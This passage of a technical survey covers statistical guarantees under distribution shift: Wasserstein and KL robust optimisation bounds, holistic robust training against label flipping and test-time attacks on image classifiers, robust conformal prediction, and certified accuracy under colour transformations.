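The theorem of Liu and colleagues requires so many images because the neighbourhood of the sample has to contain the true distribution P. A certificate can rely on a weaker condition, because the hospital only wants to know the model's average loss. A sample average can be close to the population average even when the sample covers very little of the population. For example, ten thousand patients are enough to estimate mean blood pressure quite precisely, although they are a tiny fraction of all possible patients.

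For any distribution Q within ε of P, this gives

loss under Q ≤ worst loss around P ≤ worst loss around the sample + sampling error

The left inequality is true by definition, so only the right one needs to be proved. The radius now has to cover only the real shift, because a separate term accounts for sampling error.

### Why the worst loss behaves like an average

In the dual formula for the worst loss, the data enter only through an average, to which the formula adds λε^p. It is the average of

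φ_λ(z) = sup over z′ of [ L(z′) − λ d(z, z′)^p ]

For a fixed model and a fixed λ, φ_λ assigns one number to each data point. If the loss L always lies between 0 and B, so does φ_λ. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result on averages of independent bounded quantities, then limits the gap between the sample average and the population average of φ_λ, whatever the dimension of the data. With 10,000 points and B = 1, the population average exceeds the sample average by more than 0.012 at most 5% of the time.

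With a W_1 budget of 0.1 and λ = 2, every sampled point has φ_λ = 0 for the two-point classifier with its threshold at 0.5, so the bound is 0.2 + 0 + 0.012. With 95% confidence, the error rate is at most 21.2% on every distribution within 0.1 of the population.

After training, a hospital could apply this argument to 10,000 held-out scans. That many scans would be enough, but the hospital would also need a proved upper bound on φ_λ for each one, which is hard to get for a neural network.

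The argument doesn't apply directly to the training data, because the developer chose the model to fit those data. The bound must then hold for every model the developer might have chosen, and for every λ. Lee and Raginsky prove a bound of this kind for a limited class of models. They measure the size of the class by

H = integral over u > 0 of √(log N(u))

where N(u) is the number of loss functions needed to approximate every loss function in the class to within u at every data point. If the losses also have Lipschitz constant K, then with 95% confidence the trained model's worst loss around P exceeds the lowest achievable in the class by at most

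48H/√n + 48K·diam^p/(√n·ε^(p−1)) + 3B·√(log(40)/(2n))

The middle term accounts for the search over λ. Moving points within the budget can raise a K-Lipschitz loss by at most Kε on average, so an optimal λ satisfies λε^p ≤ Kε, and the search can be limited to the interval from 0 to K/ε^(p−1). With p = 1 the interval doesn't depend on ε, but with p = 2 the middle term is proportional to 1/ε.

Lee and Raginsky also give a bound that doesn't require a common Lipschitz constant, provided the class contains at least one model whose loss grows in a controlled way. The term that replaces the middle one becomes very large as ε shrinks, and their example of a steady and a brittle model suggests why. With ten training points and a W_1 radius of 0.01, DRO picks the steady model only if at least one point is above 0.9. In 35% of samples (0.9^10), no point is above 0.9, and DRO picks the brittle model,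 as ERM would.

### Large models need large samples

These bounds replace the dimension of the data with the size of the model class, which is a good trade for a linear model with a few features. It is a bad one for a neural network. Birrell and Shen work out an explicit case for ordinary adversarial training, with k parameters confined to a ball of radius 1. If changing the parameters by some distance changes the loss by at most that distance, and the loss lies between 0 and 1, their complexity term is at most

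48·√(2k/n)

ResNet-18 has about 11 million parameters and CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, so the term is about 1,000. The loss can't exceed 1, yet the term would be about 21 even without the factor of 48. Reducing it to 0.1 would take about 460,000 images per parameter, or 5 trillion images. The result is vacuous for this network, as the Wasserstein-KL theorem was, but here the cause is the number of parameters.

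In *Statistical Inference for Adversarial Training*, Kim and Kwon (2026) let the classifier be any measurable function, rather than limiting the class, and base their sample sizes on results about optimal transport.

### Radii that stay fixed as the sample grows

*Statistical Properties of Robust Learning under Distributional Shifts* (Li, Mao and colleagues, 2026) points out that most theory of Wasserstein DRO assumes a radius that shrinks to zero as data accumulate, which guards against overfitting but not against a lasting shift.

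They name Azizian, Iutzeler and Malick (2023) as an exception. *Exact Generalization Guarantees for (Regularized) Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Models* proves bounds that allow a fixed radius and, according to Li and colleagues, don't deteriorate with the dimension of the data. Like Lee and Raginsky, Azizian and colleagues work with the dual formula. According to Birrell and Shen, their results need stricter assumptions about the loss when the radius is fixed than when it shrinks. Birrell and Shen also note that some other fixed-radius bounds never reach zero, however large the sample.

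Their own bounds for pure transport have no term that depends on the radius, so they avoid the 1/ε^(p−1) term in Lee and Raginsky's bound. The bounds also allow soft limits on movement, which apply no penalty up to some distance and a growing penalty beyond it. Earlier theory covered only Wasserstein costs, although developers already used soft limits in adversarial training.

### Reweighting the data before moving it

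Birrell and Shen extend the approach to neighbourhoods that combine transport with KL divergence. They use an OT-regularised divergence (OT stands for optimal transport), which for KL is

D(Q ‖ P) = minimum over P′ of { KL(P′ ‖ P) + transport cost from P′ to Q }

An adversary first reweights P to get P′, then moves the points of P′ to get Q. Both steps share a budget b. Liu and colleagues have the adversary move the points first, give each step its own budget, and measure the reweighting in the opposite direction, as KL(P′ ‖ Q).

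This matters for shift C, in which a faulty sensor sends a tenth of the readings to 5. In the neighbourhood of Liu and colleagues, the KL step can put those readings at 5 with a KL budget of 0.105, even though P has no mass there. It would need the same budget if the faulty readings were at 5,000. In Birrell and Shen's neighbourhood, the KL step can't put mass where P has none, so the transport step has to move the readings to 5.

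If the transport cost is ordinary distance and there are no labels, the route with the smallest total first raises the weight of the point at 1 from 50% to 55%, which adds a KL divergence of 0.005. It then moves 10% of the mass from 1 to 5, which adds a transport cost of 0.4. Shift C therefore needs b = 0.405. It would need about 4.9 if the faulty readings were at 50. A neighbourhood of this kind suits faults that are limited in size, while one that applies transport first also tolerates extreme readings, as long as they are rare.

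Reweighting before transport can cover shifts that transport alone can't. Suppose a second hospital has 70% ill patients instead of 50%, and its scanner has drifted by 0.1. If labels can't change, no budget for transport alone covers this hospital. The OT-regularised divergence is finite, at 0.082 for the reweighting plus 0.1 for the drift, because the KL step can change how common each label is.

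The dual formula for the KL version is

worst loss = minimum over λ > 0 of { λb + λ log( average of e^(φ_λ(z)/λ) ) }

where φ_λ now uses the chosen transport cost in place of d^p. When λ is large, the logarithmic term is close to the ordinary average of φ_λ. When λ is small, the points with the highest φ_λ dominate it.

Every λ gives an upper bound. First, the loss under Q is at most the average of φ_λ under P′ plus λ times the transport cost. Second, a standard inequality for KL divergence bounds that average by λ·KL(P′ ‖ P) plus the logarithmic term. The transport cost and the KL divergence add up to at most b, so the loss under Q is at most the expression in braces.

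For the two-point classifier, b = 0.1 gives a worst-case error rate of 20%, the same as with transport alone, because both points are equally far from the threshold and reweighting them doesn't help the adversary. Raising b to 0.182, which is enough to cover the second hospital, gives 36%. Liu and colleagues' neighbourhood gave 41% with 0.1 in each budget, because its KL step could increase the weight of errors that transport had already caused.

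### The concentration inequality and its assumptions

Birrell and Shen prove that the lowest worst loss achievable around the sample is close to the lowest achievable around P. In each direction, the probability that the two differ by more than R + t is at most

e^(−2nt²/B²) + e^(−2nt²/(AB)²) + sum over labels y of e^(−2n(p_y − p_0)²)

Here p_y is the share of label y in the population, and p_0 is any positive number below the smallest share. For KL, A can be e^c/p_0, where c is the largest transport cost between two inputs with the same label. R depends on the size of the model class and, for suitable penalties, shrinks at a rate of √(log(n)/n). A companion theorem shows that a model trained on the sample is also nearly the best around P if training comes close to the true minimum.

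The inequality assumes that:

- there are finitely many labels, and changing a label has infinite cost;
- the loss lies between 0 and B, and is Lipschitz in the input with the same constant for every model;
- every move between inputs with the same label has a finite, bounded cost, which rules out the hard limit of ordinary adversarial training;
- the penalty for long moves eventually grows faster than distance (plain distance, as in the examples above, satisfies the dual formula but not this condition);
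- a finite number of models can approximate the class to any given accuracy, and the integral in R is finite.

Every label must appear often enough in the sample because the adversary may put most of the weight on the label with the highest losses. If that label is missing, the worst-case loss computed from the sample can be far too low. For a disease that affects one patient in a thousand, even with p_0 set to half that share, the disease's term in the sum stays above 5% until n reaches about 6 million.

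The constant A also greatly increases the number of examples needed. Suppose there are ten equally common labels, with B = 1, c = 1 and p_0 = 0.09. Bringing the middle term below 5% at t = 0.05 takes about 550,000 examples, compared with 600 for the term without A. If c is 5, the middle term requires 1.6 billion. These figures leave out R, which also grows with A. Birrell and Shen report no experiments, so their paper doesn't show how close the two worst losses are in practice.

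### Bounding the loss on one target

A DRO certificate concerns the worst distribution in the neighbourhood, but a hospital will use its model on one particular distribution. Li and colleagues therefore bound the excess loss on a given target Q, which is the model's loss on Q minus J_Q, the lowest loss any model in the class could achieve there. They bound it for ERM, DRO with a W_1 neighbourhood, and robust satisficing, which Long, Sim and Zhou proposed in 2023.

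Robust satisficing has no neighbourhood. The user accepts a loss on the sample of up to τ, which is the lowest achievable sample loss plus a tolerance s. The method then picks the model with the smallest k for which

loss under Q − τ ≤ k · W_1(Q, sample)

for every distribution Q, however distant. The number k measures how quickly the loss can rise as the distribution shifts, and it never exceeds K. A larger tolerance can buy a smaller k.

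Assuming that the data space is bounded and the losses are bounded and K-Lipschitz, Li and colleagues obtain these bounds on excess loss:

| Method | Effect of the shift | Penalty for robustness |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | K · W_1(P, Q) | none |
| DRO | K · distance from the neighbourhood to Q | Λ(ε) |
| Robust satisficing | k · W_1(P, Q) | s |

Each bound also includes a sampling error of order 1/√n and J_P − J_Q, the difference between the lowest achievable losses on the two distributions. The DRO bound uses the neighbourhood around P. Λ(ε) is the most the loss of the best model for P can rise within that neighbourhood, so it grows with the radius.

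The DRO bound takes four steps.

1. Let Q′ be the member of the neighbourhood closest to Q. The DRO model's loss on Q is at most its loss on Q′ plus K · W_1(Q′, Q).
2. Its loss on Q′ is at most its worst loss around P, which is at most its worst loss around the sample plus sampling error.
3. DRO minimises the worst loss around the sample, so this is no higher than the same quantity for the best model for P.
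4. Apart from more sampling error, that quantity is at most J_P + Λ(ε). Subtracting J_Q gives the bound.

The distance from the neighbourhood to Q is W_1(P, Q) − ε, or zero if Q is inside, because mixing a growing share of Q into P moves the mixture towards Q. Λ(ε) is at most Kε, so, ignoring sampling error, the DRO bound is no higher than the ERM bound if the radius doesn't exceed the true shift. With a larger radius, the penalty can make the DRO bound higher.

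### A case where the ERM bound is exact

Li and colleagues show with a small example that the term K · W_1(P, Q) for ERM can't be improved in general. In the example, a model is a number x between 0 and 1, and its loss at a data point z is |1 − xz|, so K = 1. All the source data are at z = 1, so ERM picks x = 1, which has zero loss there. On any target, its loss is the average of |1 − z|, which equals the W_1 distance between the source and the target.

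DRO also picks x = 1 for any radius ε below 1, because its worst-case loss, 1 − x + εx, falls as x rises. Robust satisficing picks x = 1 − s. The table gives the losses when all the target data are at a single point, with a DRO radius of 0.5 and a tolerance of 0.6. Since J_P is zero here, the bounds apply to the loss itself.

| Target point | ERM and DRO: loss | ERM bound | DRO bound | Satisficing: loss | Satisficing bound |
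|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no shift) | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.2 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0.2 | 1.4 |
| −1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1.4 | 1.4 |

DRO improves neither the loss nor the bound here. Robust satisficing does better on the three shifted targets, but its loss is 0.6 higher if nothing changes. The ERM bound is tight in this example, but on another problem ERM's loss may rise much more slowly than K times the distance.

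### A better bound does not mean a better model

Li and colleagues write that robust methods "do better" than the ERM baseline, meaning that the shift terms in their bounds are more favourable. This does not imply that the DRO model has a lower loss on the target.

With unlimited data, the DRO bound also holds for ERM, although Li and colleagues don't draw this conclusion. ERM then picks the best model for P, whose loss on Q′ is at most J_P + Λ(ε) by the definition of Λ(ε). Moving from Q′ to Q adds at most K · W_1(Q′, Q), and subtracting J_Q gives the DRO bound. The bound in the ERM row is higher only because it uses the looser Kε in place of Λ(ε), so comparing the two bounds can't show which model is better.

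DRO gives the lowest worst-case loss over its neighbourhood, but the real target may not be the worst case. In Lee and Raginsky's example, the steady model that DRO selects is the worse choice if the data don't shift.

### Simulations with two products

Li and colleagues compare the methods on a newsvendor problem with two products. Demand for each averages 50 with a standard deviation of 2. Each unsold item costs 1, and each missed sale costs 3 for product 1 and 5 for product 2. The seller can order at most 105 items in total.

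The robust methods cover only shifts in average demand, with the bell-curve shape unchanged. Without this restriction, W_1 DRO would give the same order as ERM, as Li and colleagues note, citing earlier work by Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn. With one product, this happens because the adversary can add the same amount to the expected cost of every order, so the cheapest order stays the cheapest.

In one set of simulations, the seller knows the size of the shift but not its direction. For each size, Li and colleagues drew 500 random directions and set the DRO radius to the true size. DRO had lower losses than robust satisficing overall, and robust satisficing did worse than ERM. Compared with ERM, DRO did better in some directions and worse in others. It orders more of product 2, because running out of it is expensive. This reduces losses when demand for product 2 rises, but when demand for product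 1 rises instead, the extra stock is of the wrong product. DRO gained more in favourable directions than it lost in the others, and the gains grew with the size of the shift.

In the other set, the seller knew the direction of the shift but had to guess its size. The true size was 16, and the guesses ranged from a third of that to four times that, with 50 directions for each product.

When demand rose mainly for product 2, DRO and robust satisficing both beat ERM at guesses far below the true size, and robust satisficing could beat DRO. DRO did better than robust satisficing at guesses above the true size, though its losses rose as the guess became very large. When demand rose mainly for product 1, DRO stayed close to ERM for small guesses and did increasingly worse for large ones, while robust satisficing got worse quickly.

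These simulations fairly test the theory's mechanism, but the robust methods use information that ERM doesn't. The seller knows that demand keeps its shape, and knows either the size or the direction of the shift. Even so, a correct radius didn't guarantee an improvement over ERM.

A radius that is too large can also lead to worse decisions. Li and colleagues simulated a network of ten shops that order stock before an increase in demand. When early orders were cheap and the guessed increase was too big, DRO overstocked and had substantially higher total costs than ERM.

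### Where the radius comes from

When unlabelled inputs from the new domain are available, Lee and Raginsky set the radius to the Wasserstein distance between the two samples of inputs, plus a correction for the sampling error in each. This relies on their domain-adaptation assumption that only the inputs have changed.

The corrections depend on dimension, which the loss bounds had avoided, because the user is again estimating a distance between whole distributions. Liu and colleagues cite 13 dimensions for handwritten digits. With that dimension and p = 1, halving a correction requires 8,192 times as much data.

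Lee and Raginsky bound the resulting model's excess loss on the new domain by 2Kε plus sampling error. If a scanner has drifted by ε = 0.1 and K = 1, the bound is at least 0.2 even with unlimited data. ERM's bound is at least as good in that limit, because its shift term and J_P − J_Q are each at most Kε.

Developers who have no data from the new domain need some other knowledge of the shift. Li and colleagues cite *Robust Generalization Despite Distribution Shift via Minimum Discriminating Information* (Sutter, Krause and Kuhn, 2021) for the result that reliable learning is generally impossible under arbitrary unknown shifts.

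Suppose a model trained at one hospital may be used at either of two others. These two have identical scans, but every scan labelled healthy at one is labelled ill at the other. Any classifier's error rates at the two hospitals add up to 100%, so at one of them it is wrong at least half the time. More training data from the original hospital can't help, because the data are the same whichever hospital receives the model. A small enough radius would exclude one of the two hospitals, but the training sample can't justify choosing that radius.

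## Guarantees when a fraction of the data changes arbitrarily

Suppose a hospital's worn scanner shifts every pixel value by up to 0.02, on a scale from 0 to 1, and one scan in 200 comes out blank. The shift alone would satisfy W_∞ ≤ 0.02. But if every normal scan has a pixel that differs from the blank image by about 0.9, the few blank scans raise the W_∞ distance to about 0.9. A certificate with a radius that large is useless because it would allow the adversary to blank every scan.

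An LP_ε neighbourhood limits each fault separately, here with ε = 0.02 for the drift and ρ = 0.005 for the blank scans. Every point first moves by up to ε, which is a W_∞ step, and then up to a fraction ρ of the mass changes arbitrarily, which is a total variation step.

Aolaritei and colleagues also show that the drift, the failures and the replacements can all depend on the original data point and on each other. The neighbourhood therefore covers a scanner that fails only on patients with metal implants, as long as those patients make up at most a fraction ρ of the total.

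For a classifier that gets at least one possible input wrong, the worst error rate over the neighbourhood is easy to write down:

worst error rate = error rate when an attacker can move every input by up to ε, plus ρ

The certified error rate is capped at 100%. The two-point classifier with its threshold at 0.5 makes no errors under a W_∞ budget of 0.1, so with ρ = 0.05 its certified error rate is 5%. A W_1 budget of 0.1 gave a certified error rate of 20%.

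The arbitrary changes can include changes of label. If half of a hospital's patients are healthy and it reclassifies a fifth of them as ill, 10% of the data have new labels. An adversarial certificate with an infinite cost for relabelling does not cover this, but an LP_ε neighbourhood with ρ = 0.1 does. The certified error rate then rises by ten percentage points, so a large change of domain can make the bound uninformative.

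### Holistic robust training

Bennouna and colleagues combine an LP step with a KL step in a method called holistic robust training. They say it protects against "corruption", meaning poisoned training data and attacks at test time. Poisoning drastically changes a fraction of the training data, for instance by flipping labels. A test-time attack, which they call evasion, changes every input slightly. In their introduction, they list blur and street noise as natural causes of similar changes, but they did not test on fog, blur or sensor noise.

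The method has three parameters. The budget ε limits how far an attack can move a test input, ρ is the fraction of the training data that may be poisoned, and γ allows for sampling error. The neighbourhood of the training sample P_n contains every Q for which some P′ satisfies

LP_ε(P_n, P′) ≤ ρ and KL(P′ ‖ Q) ≤ γ

When ρ and γ are zero, minimising the worst loss over this neighbourhood is ordinary adversarial training. For the two-point classifier with ε = 0.1 and ρ = 0.05, increasing γ from 0 to 0.1 raises the certified error rate from 5% to about 21%.

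The certificate needs a safety margin δ. Suppose poisoning affects at most a fraction ρ − δ of the training points, and the attack moves each test input by at most ε − δ. Then, with probability at least 1 − (4/δ)^m·e^(−γn), every model's loss on the attacked test data is at most its worst loss over the neighbourhood. Here n is the number of training points and m the number of covering balls of radius δ, as in the theorem of Liu and colleagues. The proof links the poisoned sample to the test distribution:

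1. Undoing the poisoning changes at most a fraction ρ − δ of the sample.
2. With the stated probability, some P′ is within KL budget γ of the true distribution P and can be reached from the clean sample by moving all but a fraction δ of the mass by at most δ.
3. The attack moves every point of P by at most ε − δ.
4. Making the attack before the KL step, instead of after it, leaves the worst loss unchanged. The transport steps then come one after another and their budgets add up, to ε for the distance and ρ for the fraction.

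Like that theorem, this one fails for ordinary image collections, because almost every photograph needs its own ball. The attack in the main experiments has a Euclidean size of 0.1. If ε is set to match, δ must be below 0.1 and γ must exceed about 3.7. The largest γ in those experiments was 0.2, so the theorem guarantees nothing about the trained networks.

Bennouna and colleagues also prove that, as n grows, no smaller bound can keep the chance of failure falling as fast as e^(−γn) for every distribution and attacker. Because this result concerns only the exponent, it leaves open whether a better proof could reduce the factor (4/δ)^m, which causes the trouble with images.

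### Failures in use instead of in training

In this certificate, ρ refers to the training data, but a worn scanner fails after the hospital has started using the model. Bennouna and colleagues don't extend the theorem to such failures, but it can be done by applying to P′ the same failures that turn P into the test distribution.

As with shifts that are small only on average, P′ may give more weight to the cases that fail. Suppose the scanner fails on 5% of patients, all with the same type of implant. With γ = 0.1, these patients can make up to 17% of P′, because 0.17 log(0.17/0.05) + 0.83 log(0.83/0.95) is just under 0.1. The hospital would therefore need to set ρ to about 0.17 plus the margin δ, rather than 0.05. If the failures happen at random, it can keep ρ unchanged and raise γ by −log(0.95), or about 0.05.

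### How holistic training works and performs

Holistic training, like the algorithm of Liu and colleagues, searches for an adversarial version of every image in a batch and then solves a small optimisation problem to find the most damaging weights. It adds a step that moves a fraction ρ of the weight from the images with the lowest losses to the image with the highest loss, before changing the weights further within the KL budget.

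For example, in a batch of ten images with one error, counted as a loss of 1, the error starts with 10% of the weight. Setting ρ = 0.1 doubles this to 20%, and adding γ = 0.1 raises it to about 41%. The method does not find and remove poisoned images. It may give a mislabelled image more weight, since such images tend to have high losses.

The extra optimisation problem is cheap for large networks. One pass through CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18 took 2.75 minutes, compared with 2.60 for adversarial training.

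In the main comparison, Bennouna and colleagues trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with and without flipping 10% of the training labels, and with and without attacking the test images. Some runs used only a random quarter of the training data, to increase sampling error. The table gives error rates in per cent, averaged over ten trials. The KL and total variation methods are special cases of holistic training that use only γ or only ρ.

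| Training method | All data | All data, test attack | Quarter of data, flipped labels | Quarter of data, test attack | Quarter of data, both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 9.4 | 35.4 | 28.8 | 43.9 | 52.2 |
| KL only | 9.0 | 38.1 | 28.4 | 43.9 | 49.9 |
| Total variation only | 9.8 | 40.8 | 25.3 | 43.9 | 50.6 |
| Adversarial | 10.6 | 20.2 | 30.1 | 33.8 | 40.6 |
| Holistic robust | 9.0 | 18.5 | 25.3 | 33.0 | 36.6 |

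Holistic training has the lowest error rate or ties for it in every column. With flipped labels alone, it does no better than the total variation method, so the other two parameters seem to add nothing there. It helps most when both problems occur together, where its error rate is four percentage points below that of adversarial training.

Some of this advantage may come from trying more parameter settings. Bennouna and colleagues chose each method's parameters on held-out training data. For holistic training, they tried 0, 0.05, 0.1 and 0.2 for each of three parameters, giving 64 combinations, compared with four settings for adversarial training. These values included 0.1, which was both the true attack size and the true fraction of flipped labels.

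In the trials that combined flipped labels with test attacks, the holistic method's training loss was usually above its test loss, as one would hope from the theorem. This was not true of the other methods. The theorem gives no guarantee at these settings, so the result is an experimental finding about one dataset and one kind of attack.

A separate experiment on robust overfitting set ρ to zero, which the theorem doesn't allow because the margin δ has to fit inside ρ. Holistic training ended with an error rate of 49.6% under attack, against 53.9% for adversarial training. At the best point in training, adversarial training had the lower error rate, 46.8% against 47.8%.

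A developer can use held-out data to find which parameters work best against attacks they know how to simulate, but not to estimate how far images from another hospital will differ. Poisoning is easier to assess, because the developer already has the affected data. For example, they could recheck 1,000 randomly chosen training labels and use the share of wrong ones to set ρ.

### Conformal prediction

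Conformal prediction replaces a single answer with a set of possible answers that contains the right one with a chosen probability, such as 90%. It uses a score that measures how badly a label fits an input, commonly the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the label. The hospital computes this score for the correct diagnosis on, for example, 1,000 labelled scans that the developer did not use for training. It takes the 901st smallest score as a threshold, and for each new patient it lists every diagnosis whose score is at or below the threshold. If the new patient comes from the same distribution, the score of the correct diagnosis is equally likely to take any of the 1,001 places when ranked with the other 1,000, so it is at or below the threshold at least 90% of the time.

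This argument works for any model, regardless of the number of pixels or parameters, but a poor model produces larger sets. Coverage is the probability that the set contains the correct label, so the guarantee bounds how often the set misses that label. The guarantee is vacuous when the set contains every label.

The guarantee can fail when the distribution shifts. Aolaritei and colleagues show how to repair it for LP shifts using only the scores. Let Δ be the largest change in a correct label's score that moving a data point by ε can cause. If all but a fraction ρ of the data points move by at most ε, then all but a fraction ρ of the scores change by at most Δ. A complicated shift in images can therefore be treated as a shift in a single number, regardless of the data's dimension.

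### The robust threshold

Suppose the target coverage is 1 − α, and let q be the value that a fraction 1 − α + ρ of the old scores do not exceed. After the shift, at most a fraction ρ of the data can have changed by more than Δ. At least 1 − α of the new scores are therefore no higher than q + Δ, which gives

robust threshold = (old score quantile at level 1 − α + ρ) + Δ

Aolaritei and colleagues prove that no lower threshold works for every shift in scores within these budgets. An adversary can raise all the scores by Δ, then take the fraction ρ just below the threshold and push them up to it. By the same reasoning, if the hospital keeps some threshold t, its coverage after the shift is at least the share of old scores at or below t − Δ, minus ρ.

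With a 90% target and ρ = 0.05, the hospital must use the 95th percentile of the old scores instead of the 90th. A small correction for sampling makes this the 951st smallest of 1,000 scores, since 951/1,001 − 0.05 is just over 0.9. The table shows what happens as ρ grows, using made-up score values and Δ = 0.3. The last column gives the lowest probability at which a diagnosis is included in the list.

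| ρ | Score used | Its value | Threshold | Lowest probability listed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 901st | 1.2 | 1.5 | 22% |
| 0.05 | 951st | 2.0 | 2.3 | 10% |
| 0.09 | 991st | 4.0 | 4.3 | 1.4% |
| 0.10 | 1,001st, which doesn't exist | none | infinite | 0% |

At ρ = 0.10 the list contains every diagnosis, so the guarantee is vacuous. The 90% target allows one patient in ten to be missed, and the adversary can use up that allowance by giving a tenth of the patients scores above any threshold. The threshold must then cover every other patient, and no finite sample of scores shows how high that is. If the hospital lowered its target to 80%, the threshold at ρ = 0.10 would only need to be about the 90th percentile of the scores.

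*A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) points out that the coverage in the LP result is an average over possible calibration samples (the sets of labelled scans that determine the threshold). A hospital with an unlucky sample may get less. Even without a shift, the true coverage with 1,000 calibration scans is typically about one percentage point above or below 90%. For W_∞ shifts, the paper gives a threshold with an extra margin for sampling error, so that coverage reaches its target with high probability over the calibration sample.

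A proof also needs a value for Δ. For a neural network, finding one means bounding how much the score can change within distance ε of an input. The same problem makes adversarial certificates hard to compute. Aolaritei and colleagues note that one can estimate a Lipschitz constant K for the score from data and set Δ to Kε, but they found the result rather loose.

### Tests on shifted images

Aolaritei and colleagues tested the method with a 90% target on MNIST, ImageNet and iWildCam, a collection of photographs from wildlife cameras. On MNIST and ImageNet they created the shift themselves by adding random noise of at most u to every pixel of the test images and replacing a fraction p of the test labels with neighbouring ones. The mildest setting was u = 0.25 with p = 0.01, and the most severe was u = 1 with p = 0.05.

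They set ρ to the known value of p and the drift Δ to 2u, because they found that a factor of 2 was large enough in practice. At the most severe setting, this choice of Δ lowers the probability a label needs by a factor of e² (about 7.4), on top of the effect of ρ. But nobody has proved that noise of size u can't change these scores by more than 2u, so the experiments test a rule of thumb rather than the theorem.

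Over 30 random splits of the data, ordinary conformal prediction lost more coverage as the shift grew, while the LP method stayed at or above the target. Cauchois and colleagues' method, which uses a chi-square divergence, also reached the target after Aolaritei and colleagues tuned its radius for each shift. The two methods gave prediction sets of similar size on ImageNet, but the LP sets were much smaller on MNIST. The comparison somewhat favours the LP method, because noise plus wrong labels is the kind of shift it assumes.

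The iWildCam test used a real shift, in which the model had to recognise 182 classes in photographs from cameras at new locations, with different lighting, backgrounds and animals. Aolaritei and colleagues calibrated on photographs from the old locations, then tried values of Δ from 0 to 2 and of ρ from 0 to 0.02. For the combinations that gave 90% coverage, the prediction sets contained about seven classes.

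Seven candidates out of 182 could well be useful to a biologist. But Aolaritei and colleagues found that line by measuring coverage on the labelled photographs from the new locations. Some pair of values was bound to work, because a large enough Δ always restores coverage. The test also can't show how much of the shift was drift and how much arbitrary change, because any two pairs with the same threshold produce the same sets.

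### Planning in changed environments

*When Environments Shift* (Rahaman, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) applies robust conformal prediction to a vehicle that must avoid other moving agents. The vehicle predicts where the others will go, draws a region around each prediction and plans a path that avoids these regions. The score is the largest prediction error over all agents and times, scaled so that different errors are comparable. If the regions cover the true paths with 90% probability, and the planner can always find a path that avoids the regions, the vehicle stays safe with at least 90% probability.

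The method first reduces the shift, then guards against what remains. It assumes that an observable quantity, such as traffic density, describes how the environment has changed. A generative model learns to produce prediction errors for any value of that quantity, and the vehicle calibrates on synthetic errors for current conditions. The robust margin then has to cover only the gap between synthetic and real errors.

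Rahaman and colleagues tested this in a simulated two-lane corridor with two moving obstacles. They created ten environments in which the obstacles headed for increasingly different points across the corridor. They trained the generative model on data from five of these environments and none from the other five. The observable quantity was the obstacles' average sideways speed over a short initial period.

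When the vehicle planned its whole path at the start, calibration on one fixed environment led to frequent safety violations. Synthetic calibration without a robust margin still led to some violations. With the margin, coverage reached the 90% target in all ten environments and safety was nearly perfect. Replanning at every step also reduced collisions, even where coverage was poor.

The margins in these experiments were for W_∞ shifts (ρ = 0), so the results don't show how the planner performs when a few agents behave in a completely unexpected way.

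Rahaman and colleagues set the margin in two ways: by estimating the shift from test data, with an algorithm they credit to Aolaritei and colleagues, and by using a formula that bounds the W_2 distance between real and synthetic errors from the generative model's accuracy on a small validation set. A bound on W_2 also limits LP_ε, because the fraction of mass that moves further than ε can't exceed (W_2/ε)². If W_2 is 0.02, at most 4% of the errors move by more than 0.1, so ε = 0.1 and ρ = 0.04 would be a valid pair. A bound on W_2 alone doesn't limit W_∞, because a few errors can move a long way without raising W_2 much.

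### Setting ε and ρ without target data

A hospital with labelled data from the new domain can compare the old and new scores and look for a pair of budgets that covers the difference. But it can also recalibrate on those data. Ordinary conformal prediction with a 90% target works with as few as nine labelled cases, although the sets may be large and the coverage may vary a lot. Nine cases are far too few to estimate ρ well, since each is 11% of the sample. Unlabelled data are less useful, because the relevant score is that of the correct label.

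When Rahaman and colleagues have no data from the new domain, they pool data from the most similar conditions already seen. This was reasonable in their simulations, where four of the five new environments lay between two of the training environments. The approach assumes that the shift changes gradually with an observable quantity, such as traffic density. A road with the same traffic density but different driving customs would break that assumption, and the pooled data would not reveal the problem.

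Drift and ρ are easier to bound for a known sensor. The manufacturer's tolerance may bound the drift, and records of past failures can bound ρ. If a hospital has checked 300 randomly chosen scans from a machine and found no complete failures, it can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 1%. That figure applies only to the same machine under the same conditions. For a new domain, ρ also has to cover kinds of patients the hospital has never treated and scans that doctors elsewhere would label differently.

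## Certified accuracy under changes of colour, hue and brightness

*Certifying Model Accuracy under Distribution Shifts* (Kumar, Goldstein and colleagues, 2022) certifies a neural network for a few simple changes to photographs, without having to bound its loss at every nearby input. The method measures how far the settings of a transformation move, rather than how far the pixels move, and randomises those settings before the image enters the network. *Provable Robustness against Wasserstein Distribution Shifts via Input Randomization* (Kumar, Levine and colleagues, 2023) extends this work.

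### Measuring a shift by its settings

A colour shift multiplies the red, green and blue values of an image by 2^θ_R, 2^θ_G and 2^θ_B, then rescales the image so that its highest value is 1. Before rescaling, a θ of 1 doubles a colour's values and a θ of −1 halves them. If a new camera records red 20% more strongly and blue 20% more weakly, θ is about 0.26 for red, 0 for green and −0.32 for blue.

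This change turns every pixel slightly orange in an all-white image of 32 by 32 pixels, the size used in CIFAR-10. Blue falls by 0.33, from 1 to 0.67, which is more than ten times the perturbation budget of 8/255 that Liu and colleagues used in training. Because every pixel changes, the Euclidean distance between the two images is 11.9. Yet people can still recognise the objects in a photograph with an orange tint.

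For a transformation T with settings θ, Kumar and colleagues define the distance from image x to image x′ as

d_T(x, x′) = smallest length of θ for which T(x, θ) = x′

The distance is infinite if no settings turn x into x′. For the new camera it is about 0.4, whatever the image size. The values 11.9 and 0.4 are in different units, so comparing them directly means little. It is more useful to compare each with the amount of random change, in the same units, that a classifier can tolerate.

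### Randomising the input

Kumar and colleagues' classifier applies a random colour shift to each image and then classifies the result. The underlying network can be of any kind. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter applied ordinary randomised smoothing to the large ImageNet collection in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*. That method adds pixel noise to many copies of one image, combines the predictions, and certifies a radius within which the prediction for that image can't change. Kumar and colleagues instead certify average accuracy over a whole distribution, so one random version of each image is enough.

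Their proof relies on additive composability. Applying settings θ and then settings δ must have the same effect as applying θ + δ once:

T(T(x, θ), δ) = T(x, θ + δ)

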